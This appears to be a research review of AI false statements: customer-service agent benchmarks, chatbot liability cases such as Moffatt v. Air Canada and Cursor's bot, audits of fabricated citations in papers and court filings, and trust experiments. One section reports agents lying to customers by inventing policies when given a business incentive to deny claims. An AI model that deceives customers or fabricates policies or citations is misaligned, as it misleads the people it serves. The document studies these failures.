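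*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested three models on the 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model succeeded in all four runs. The last column shows the results with a verifier, a second copy of the same model that reads the policy and the conversation before each database change and can block that change.

| Model | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that call for a refusal | 26 tasks that call for an action | All 50 tasks, with verifier |
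|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 75% | 19% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 96% | 50% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 75% | 23% | 60% |

All three models were much better at refusing forbidden requests than at carrying out permitted ones correctly. With the verifier, each model correctly handled all 24 refusal tasks on every run. But the verifier did not improve GPT 5.4's or Gemini's results on tasks that called for an action, since blocking a bad step does not ensure the agent finds the right one. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

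Some of the recorded failures may be due to ambiguous rules. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on rules with more than one reasonable reading. For instance, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade to a better cabin. It does not address whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight, yet the answer key accepts only one reading. On one of the seven tasks, three models failed all 12 attempts between them. Excluding the seven tasks would raise GPT-5's average success rate per run from 60.0 to 64.5 percent.

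A successor, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven. According to Cao, it kept the policy unchanged and settled the upgrade question in opposite ways for two tasks. Real policies also have gaps like this, and a human employee who runs into one can ask a supervisor.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

Two newer tests also assess how the agent reached its result. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and phone service. Each company procedure is a branching chart of steps. A loan agent, for example, has to verify the applicant's identity and evaluate the risk before approving anything. If the agent skips, adds or reorders a single step, the conversation scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly.

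Balaji and colleagues compared two ways of instructing the agent. GPT-4o averaged 0.56 out of 1 when its prompt contained the whole procedure, and 0.72 when a control program showed it one step at a time and chose the next step by rule. With the control program, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65, higher than GPT-4o without it. These models are old, but the comparison suggests that how a company builds its bot can matter as much as which model it buys.

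One type of error in JourneyBench is clearly a hallucination. A customer gave a credit score of 720, but the agent entered 700, which it took from an example in the tool's description. A reader could easily miss this because 700 is an ordinary credit score. Balaji and colleagues saw this type of error under both designs, though less often with the control program.

CXBench covers six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction. If the bank wants the complaint confirmed in writing, US rules require it to say so and give the customer an address. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits this notice leaves the database in the correct final state but still breaks the rule. The customer might then never send the confirmation.

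*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 such tasks. The agents reached the right result in 69.3 percent of the 840 runs, but they did so while following the required procedure in only 13.8 percent. In banking, the figures were 94.3 and 5.7 percent. GPT-5.4 reached the right result less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (64.2 percent against 77.5), but it more often did so while following the procedure (20.8 percent against 13.3).

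A language model judged much of the procedure. Of the 466 runs that had the right result but the wrong procedure, 329 failed only because of its judgment. The reported agreement rates imply that an expert who reviewed 120 runs was slightly stricter, passing 27 of them while the judge passed 33. That is reassuring, although the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge.

The rate also depends on which procedural checks are included. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself instead of leaving that to the surrounding software. Its full success rate was 0.8 percent under all the checks and 18.3 percent when the researchers dropped the checks on how it submitted the forms. The 13.8 percent figure is therefore best read as a warning about tests that measure only results. It is not an estimate of how often real bots break the law, or a hallucination rate, because an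 agent that omits a notice has not said anything false.

### False statements that the scores miss

An agent can also pass a test while telling the customer something untrue. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes how τ²-bench scores its airline and retail tasks by checking the database and whether the agent gave the customer the information they needed. Neither check covers other claims the agent makes. For example, an agent might rightly refuse a refund but falsely add that the airline never refunds tickets bought with a voucher. The run would pass because the database is correct and the customer has the required answer, but the customer may later throw away a voucher ticket that the airline would have refunded.

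Kang and colleagues' verifier also misses false statements with no action attached, because it runs only when the agent is about to change the database. CXBench comes closer to measuring such statements because its judge also checks for misleading promises, but its overall rate combines these with missing notices and other lapses.

It matters why an agent gives a false answer. Suppose a shop owes a customer a refund for an opened package. An agent that has not found the returns policy might guess that opened packages do not qualify, which is an invention. An agent that has the policy might pay the refund without the required identity check, which breaks a known rule but tells the customer nothing false. A third agent might determine that the customer is owed the refund and still reply that opened packages do not qualify. This is a lie in Ren and colleagues' sense, though the customer reads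 the same sentence as when the first agent guessed.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) was designed to distinguish lies from ignorance. Each model first received the policy and the customer's record and answered a neutral question, such as whether the customer was entitled to a refund. Only models that answered correctly went on to the scored conversation, in which the agent had a private business goal that favoured denying the claim but no instruction to lie. The 64 cases in which the customer was owed something ranged from airline refunds to vehicle recalls.

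Across 18 models, the agents made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations on average, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.5 never made them and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 52 to 54 percent of conversations. When the researchers told the agents to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 9–16 percent to more than 85 percent, so how often a model makes false claims when ordered to is a poor predictor of how often it does so when it only has an incentive.

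The agents' most common method was to invent a policy. Across both settings, false policies appeared in 82 to 96 percent of the lies in every field except debt collection. A made-up rule in a support transcript could thus be a hallucination or a lie, and someone who has only the transcript cannot tell which. The remedies differ, since a better search of the help pages will not stop an agent that already has the right page. (The neutral question covers only whether the customer was owed the main remedy. An agent that also made up a fee or a deadline may not have known the truth about that.)

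### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's bereavement fare case concerns false advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The linked policy page ruled out claims after travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could claim it later. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for the two flights and applied for the reduction on November 17, well within the 90 days. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt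 did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied a copy of them.

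Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. The airline's best argument was that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable because the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no way to know which of the two was accurate. The tribunal awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

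The case almost certainly does not belong in lists of AI hallucinations, though it often appears in them, including in a July 2026 overview, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. An Air Canada spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*). The tribunal heard no evidence on this point. The law firm McMillan suggests in *A Word of Caution* that the bot may have matched keywords to prewritten replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, it would have given the same bad advice to everyone who asked, and an employee could have fixed it by editing that reply. A language model might answer the same question correctly for one customer and wrongly for the next, which makes the error harder to find. The case is good evidence about how customers rely on a company's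 chatbot and who pays for its mistakes, but not evidence that language models invent policies.

### The Cursor support bot

The Cursor case of April 2025 did involve generated text. The support bot "Sam" told a developer by email that the coding assistant worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek quotes it.

The invented rule was convincing because it explained the logouts that users saw when they switched computers. Testing it by logging in on a second machine would have seemed to confirm it. The developer posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, where others believed the policy was real and attacked the company for it. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* quotes one user who wrote, "I don't want ten different subscriptions," before announcing a cancellation. Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue*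 (2025) describes a wave of cancellations, while eWeek reports that some users threatened to cancel. No one has published a count of the customers who left.

Cursor answered on Reddit about three hours after the complaints began there. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote that there was no such policy and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". A software fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections caused the logouts, according to a Register report reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company fixed the fault, refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labeling AI replies to support emails.

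In both cases the customers believed the company's bot, as the theory of customer support predicted. People learned of the false answer at Cursor only because a customer was angry enough to publish it.

### Whether customers should know better

Moffatt's case left open what happens when a customer knows that the answer comes from an AI. In an interview with National Magazine, technology lawyer Barry Sookman asked whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice "when you know they can be unreliable". If it is not, a label like Cursor's might protect the company as well as inform the customer.

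In a related German case, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on May 12, 2026, against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold, as Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI*. The clinic argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. According to a case summary by the law firm CMS, the claim relied on unfair competition law and sought an order to stop the false statements because they would mislead consumers. A claim of this kind can succeed before any patient has lost money, whereas Moffatt had to prove a loss.

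In June, another German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google's defence resembled Air Canada's, although the summaries are not customer support. The court rejected the arguments that users can check the statements themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to verify every statement (Tech Newsday, *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*). That reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a support bot, which exists to save customers from searching the company's policies. Neither German ruling was final when these accounts appeared.

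Some lawyers want companies to keep their bots' promises, which goes further than paying for losses. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa bases this on apparent authority, the rule that a business is bound by an agent if it has led customers to believe the agent can speak for it. On this view, a disclaimer should not protect the company, because it chose to put the bot in an official role. The argument is harder to apply to Hinojosa's own example, a Reddit post from February 2026. In it, the owner of a small British business described a customer who spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80 percent discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Someone who has to work that hard for a discount has reason to doubt that the bot is authorized to give it, so the principle that protects Moffatt would probably not help this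 customer.

### How often bots mislead customers

Disputes like these cannot show how common false answers are. A case reaches a court or a newspaper only if the customer discovers the error, cares enough to pursue it and can prove what the bot wrote, as Moffatt could with a screenshot. Customers who believe a false refusal and give up never appear in the record, and neither do those who got correct answers.

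Few studies measure hallucination rates in working products. Balaji and colleagues report that systems with their step-by-step design handle more than 6,000 calls a day for client companies, but that figure does not show how many callers heard something false. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a study of Korean financial chatbots, estimates a hallucination rate of about 21.9 percent for a deployed system that answers from retrieved documents. In an internal field test, experts inspected 434 of the answers flagged as errors and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, and the study applied that proportion to all the flagged answers.

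The published figures imply that the test covered roughly 2,300 answers, of which about 960 were flagged. Counting only the confirmed cases would give a rate of about 10 percent. The true rate could be higher than 21.9 percent if the unflagged answers contained errors. The count also includes 11 wrongful refusals, which many definitions of hallucination exclude. Because the test was internal, its questions may not resemble what customers ask. The test also does not show how many users would have acted on the false answers, which is where support bots should differ most from the other products.

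## Counts of fabricated citations in research papers and court filings

Fabricated citations are easier to count than a support bot's false answers because research papers and many court decisions are public, and anyone with a good index can check whether a cited source exists. These counts cover errors that the person using the AI did not catch, which tests of a model's raw output cannot measure.

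### How a model makes up a reference

A model without a search tool writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. For a paper that thousands of others cite, the prediction is usually correct because the same authors, title and journal appear together many times in the training text. For an obscure paper, the model may have learned what references in the field look like but not which authors, title and journal belong together. It might start with a researcher who often writes on the subject, then add a title made of the field's usual terms, a well-known journal and a recent year, each fitting what came before, and so cite a paper that doesn't exist.

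*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference that had the title and venue of a real paper, but every listed author was wrong. All of them were prominent scholars in the field who had published nothing together that year.

If this account is right, fabrication should be more common on little-studied topics. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested this in June 2025 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. They asked it for a general and a specialised literature review on each of three mental disorders, then searched several databases for all 176 works it cited. It had invented 6 percent of the citations on major depression, 28 percent on binge eating disorder and 29 percent on body dysmorphic disorder, the last two both much less studied than depression.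 Most of the invented citations included a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article, and 21 of these 33 DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

The 176 citations come from only six texts, and errors within one text may be related, so they are weaker evidence than 176 independent citations would be. Narrowing the topic had no consistent effect on the share of invented citations. The share was higher in the specialised review than in the general one for binge eating disorder (46 percent against 17), but lower for body dysmorphic disorder (24 percent against 32).

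Newer results from another narrow field are no better. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions, reports that 27 percent of the references from a GPT model and 50 percent of those from Grok did not exist.

### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fabricated citations in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three servers where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

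The researchers first searched for each title in two large publication databases, which matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic sources, and re-extracted some titles that software had misread. After a second search, 1.54 percent remained unmatched. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they accepted a title if they found the paper itself or at least three works that cited it. One citing work was not enough, because Google Scholar can list an invented paper once somebody cites it.

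Some real works fail all these searches, such as those in small journals that the databases do not cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore used November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as a baseline and counted only the rise in unmatched references since then. They also adjusted for changes in which journals and conferences people cite. If 0.3 percent of references had no match in that month and 0.7 percent have none now, the estimated fabrication rate is 0.4 percent. About four in seven of the unmatched references would then be fabricated, but the method cannot identify which ones.

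By August 2025, fabricated citations had reached an estimated 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated citations across the four collections for all of 2025. Their data stop in August, so they projected the last four months from an exponential curve. They estimated about 12,700 for August alone, so the projected months probably account for more than a third of the annual total.

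The researchers call the total conservative. They excluded the 18 percent of references that gave no title, and their method counts as real any reference with a real title and invented authors, like the one in computing education. But the estimate would be too high if anything made real references harder to match after 2022. Eight students looked up 100 unmatched references from each collection by hand. The share they judged fabricated agreed with the estimates, though a sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

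A second group of researchers found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references and identified 4,406 as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimate nearly twice that many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Topaz's group found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers from 2025, or 0.2 percent. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

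Part of the gap must come from the methods, since Topaz's group counted only references it could individually identify as fabricated. That does not obviously explain such a large difference, so the true number remains uncertain. The trend is more certain, since both groups found the sharpest rise in mid-2024, and the rate Topaz's group found rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in 2026.

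Audits of this kind can also greatly overcount fabricated citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which reported that 17 percent of citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. Most of those failures occurred because software misread the papers' PDF files. Using the source files instead, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. Zhao and colleagues also extracted millions of arXiv references from PDFs, but subtracting the baseline removes reading errors if they were equally common before ChatGPT.

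### Where fabricated citations cluster and who catches them

Rates of fabricated citations were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, they rose with the estimated use of AI in writing (correlation of 0.44). Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates than those by large teams. On arXiv, the last authors of papers with fabricated citations, often the senior members of a team, had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors of comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27 percent.

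Most of the rise came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references had no match, rather than from a few authors who pasted in whole invented bibliographies. This suggests that authors took a mixture of real and invented references from a model and did not check them all. In smaller audits, the fabricated references were more concentrated in a few papers. Eleven of the 13 that İlter found were in two papers, and *Testing Our Foundations* reports 30 fabricated references across 14 papers, including seven in one paper.

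The real people named in the invented references had published 69 percent more papers than the authors named in comparable genuine references. This fits the account of how models compose references, because prolific authors' names appear most often in the training text.

Moderators and journals removed few of the fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and estimate that 78.8 percent of fabricated citations in submissions still passed moderation. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check references and sometimes do not open the full text. The researchers also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the fabricated citations were still there. This figure covers only papers that journals accepted, so it excludes fabrications that reviewers stopped by rejecting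 the paper.

Rates of fabricated citations were lower in the most prestigious tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least prestigious tenth, but they did not vary consistently with prestige in between. The Decoder reports that arXiv has since threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources.

Checking citations may also get harder. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that appear only in other papers' reference lists and match no real publication, so an author who searches for an invented title may now find an entry for it and conclude that the paper exists.

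### Court filings

The most widely used count for courts is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a vendor that analysed the data. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, typically fake citations but sometimes other made-up arguments. A party's allegation is normally not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

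The number of court cases involving AI hallucinations has grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded a total of 149 cases by June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, an increase of about three a day. From then until October 2026, the average was five new cases a day.

In a smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64 percent of entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18 percent as involving lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones.

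One recent English case shows why the labels matter. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had decided to continue prosecuting a child. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 ruling, three times. Rose (2026) reported in November, in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, that no such ruling exists. The prosecutor told the court that the citation was a mistake for *R v JTB*, which the House of Lords decided in 2009. The child's lawyers objected that the principles in the record were not in that case either.

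The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome. The outcome depended on whether the principles were wrong in law, and the judges rejected the criticisms of them. They did not explain where *R v J* came from. People also misremember case names, so the citation is confirmed as fabricated but not as an AI hallucination.

The CPS did admit to using AI-generated citations in an earlier case, an extradition appeal decided in July 2026. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS cited two invented authorities in its grounds of opposition in 2025, and a junior barrister repeated them in a later document. The court did not notice them when it considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. The barrister eventually questioned them, shortly before the other side did, and the prosecution left them out of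 its main written argument without explaining why. The invented authorities did not affect the judgment, but only because somebody caught them before the hearing.

### Why the counts give no error rate

A fabricated citation enters Charlotin's database only if the person filing it missed the error and someone else then caught it. In a journal article, it must also get past the reviewers and editors. These counts are good evidence that checks fail, but they do not show how often a model invents a citation when someone asks for one, because nobody knows how many people asked. For example, 2,184 cases would be about 2 percent of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but about 0.02 percent of ten million. The British figures also do not show that people without lawyers make more mistakes per filing, since they may use AI more often.

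Zhao and colleagues' percentages have the same limitation. Their denominator is every reference in the collection, including those that authors found without AI.

Court cases involving fabricated citations may be increasing because more people are using AI, because models are fabricating more citations, or because judges and opposing lawyers are checking more carefully. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much of the increase, because it would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak, since lawyers check filings in current disputes and have little reason to reread old ones.

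In a controlled test for *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from around 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2 percent for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1.

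Newer models also cited more cases per document, so a lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer errors. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases but produced the fewest errors, so obscurity does not explain the rise in errors. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

### Using AI to find false citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch these errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-generated text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included citations to nonexistent cases, wrong case names or page numbers, slightly altered quotations, and false accounts of what the court had decided. They also added 300 AI-written summaries of rulings, most of them inaccurate.

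The best system, an agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases, caught 84.4 percent of the false citations but scored only 55.0 percent on F1, a measure that also penalises false alarms. Together, these figures imply that only about 41 percent of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false. A typical brief would contain far fewer, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms. Outside the test, the agent also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use.

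The agent reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It caught 83.2 percent of misrepresented rulings but only 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers. Some failures occurred because the agent needed text or page numbering from commercial databases that require a subscription. People without a lawyer face the same obstacle when they try to check citations.

### When a citation misleads the model

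Other AI systems also read published papers and filings, and a citation can affect how a model judges a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims about law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared once without a citation and again with a real or an invented one. The citations included only an author, a year and a journal or other venue.

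Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised every model's error rate, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's rate rose from about 18 to 37 percent. Real citations had a similar effect on six of the seven models, so the increase did not depend on the source being fake.

The results for false claims suggest that what looks like misplaced deference to authority has another cause in some models. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, error rates on false claims were 6.5 to 13.9 points lower when the claims came with an invented citation. Their errors on true claims also rose the most. The simplest explanation is that the citation made these models more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini instead made more errors on both kinds of claim, whereas deference would predict more errors only on false ones.

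How the claims and citations were paired may have contributed to the suspicion. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the real citations attached to general-knowledge claims were to unrelated papers. A medical journal cited for a fact about a film gives some reason for distrust, even if the fact is true. The effect could be quite different in a retrieval product, where the model can read the cited passage.

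## Randomised experiments on citations and trust

Citations can influence people as well as models. If an invented source makes a false answer more believable, readers will miss and act on more errors, so the product's exposure rises even though its error rate stays the same. Researchers can test part of this by showing similar groups of people the same answers with and without citations. Most of these experiments measure how much people say they trust the answers, and only a few measure how much people rely on them.

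### The same answers with and without references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 American adults online in spring 2024. Each participant rated answers to the same nine search queries. Five queries concerned political disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four were common searches, such as how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from AI Overviews, Google's AI search summaries.

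One group saw plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a statement that AI had not written it. Each of the other four groups saw the AI version with one addition: reference links, coloured highlighting of uncertain claims, a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

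Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend.

The table shows the effects in points on the seven-point scale. The first five rows compare each group with the one that saw plain AI answers, and the last three compare two versions of an addition that the same people saw. The p-values show how often a difference at least that large appeared when Li and Aral reshuffled the assignments at random, so a low value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

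| Change | Trust | p | Willingness to share | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search instead of AI | +0.04 | 0.27 | +0.14 | 0.02 |
| References | +0.09 | 0.03 | +0.12 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | <0.01 | −0.18 | <0.01 |
| Helpfulness figure | +0.02 | 0.64 | +0.02 | 0.68 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | 0.77 | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| One bad reference instead of all valid | −0.02 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
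| Only uncertain claims highlighted, instead of both kinds | −0.34 | <0.01 | −0.49 | <0.01 |
| Low helpfulness figure instead of high | −0.21 | <0.01 | −0.29 | <0.01 |

References raised trust by only about 1.5 percent of the scale's range. The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine queries and was stronger among people without a college degree.

The paper's abstract states that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the evidence for this is weak. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. In the reshuffling test, chance alone produced a trust gap as large as the observed one 27 percent of the time. The drop in willingness to share is better supported, but the two groups also saw different layouts, so the AI label may not be the only cause.

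To test whether the quality of the references affected trust, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a bad one. For five queries the new link was broken, and for two it led to an irrelevant page. Each participant saw a bad link in three of these seven answers. The bad links made no detectable difference to trust, and Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid. However, the data are also compatible with bad links reducing trust by 0.05 points or slightly more, which would be over half of what references added.

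Google's answer on how governments fight inflation was wrong before the researchers made any changes. It included measures against deflation, such as higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about deflation. The inflation question was one of the three queries for which references significantly raised trust. Participants apparently opened few of the links, since pages with references got on average only a third of a click more than pages without them. People also spent about six seconds longer on pages with references.

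Highlighting had a larger effect than references. Li and Aral marked statements with valid references in green and claims that other online sources contradicted in orange. According to the abstract, this made people less trusting "whether that confidence is high or low", but nobody saw green highlighting alone. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If between a third and half of the answers participants saw were orange-only, the two-colour version lowered trust by about 0.04 points at most, and possibly not at all, so nearly all the loss would come from the orange-only answers. Since the orange claims were disputed, some of that loss looks like calibrated trust rather than a flaw in the design.

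The helpfulness figures, by contrast, were random numbers, but participants still trusted answers with low figures 0.21 points less than answers with high ones. This difference was more than twice the effect of references.

The trust experiment is still a preprint. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) followed it with *The Rise of AI Search*, an analysis of 24,000 queries in 243 countries, which found that AI search expanded rapidly between 2024 and 2025. Many more people therefore see answers like these than when the experiment took place.

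### Answers to people's own questions

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025) had 303 participants each type ten questions of their choice into a website. The website passed each question to GPT-4 and returned up to three sentences of its reply, with zero, one or five citations depending on the group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

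Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got relevant ones, which were web pages returned by a Google search for the text of the answer. The other 87 got random pages that the software had found for other participants' questions. Even the relevant pages were not the model's sources, because the search ran after the model had written its answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a citation looks appropriate, not whether it supports the claim.

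Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a product gains little trust by adding more links after the first. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations would still add about 0.13 points compared with no citations. They say that even random citations raise trust, but they report no test of whether this 0.13 differs from zero.

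### Why checking goes with lower trust

The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. Ding and colleagues counted this as a check and recorded checks on 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. Among participants who saw five citations per answer, 58 percent checked at least once, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one. Some of these checks may have been accidental, since the mouse is more likely to pass over a number by chance when there are five.

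Hovering is a weak form of checking because an address reveals much less than the page. *Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026) distinguishes between starting a check, doing it well, reaching the right verdict and deciding whether to rely on the answer. The 9.8 percent figure measures only the first of these. People may not go much further when they have the chance. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study in which users often settled for a familiar website name and almost never asked the chatbot for evidence.

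Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which they took to imply that people are less watchful of those they trust. But participants chose which answers to check, so the result is only a correlation. Doubt may have led them to check, as the theory holds, or checking may have created doubt, since they could see the address before rating the answer and an address from an unrelated site looks suspicious. Something about the question could also have caused both. For example, a person who asks about their own medication may be warier of any answer and more inclined to look at the source.

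Researchers have to control who checks the answers to separate these explanations. *Chat but Verify* describes an experiment in which 477 people used an AI assistant that gave them misinformation. Some participants saw only a cue that they could verify it, others had to verify it, and others could choose to. Those who chose to verify the information found it less credible. This suggests that checking can cause distrust when an answer is false, although people who chose to check may have been more doubtful from the start. The experiment doesn't show how checking affects trust in a true answer.

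How often people check probably also depends on their task. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate answers and had no stake in whether those answers were right. In a preliminary study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people used ChatGPT to answer objective questions and looked for sources to verify details.

### Whether bad citations lose trust

The results of the two main experiments appear to conflict. Trust was lower with random citations than with relevant ones in Ding and colleagues' data, but a bad link did not detectably reduce trust in Li and Aral's. The participants saw quite different material, as the table shows.

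| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine chosen by the researchers | Participants' own |
| How citations appeared | Clickable links | Numbers that revealed a web address on hovering |
| Bad citations in an affected answer | One | All of them, whether one or five |
| Type of bad citation | Broken link (five queries) or irrelevant page (two) | Page found for someone else's question |
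| Comparison | Different answers rated by the same people | Different groups of people |
| Change in trust | −0.02 on a 7-point scale | −0.27 on a 10-point scale |

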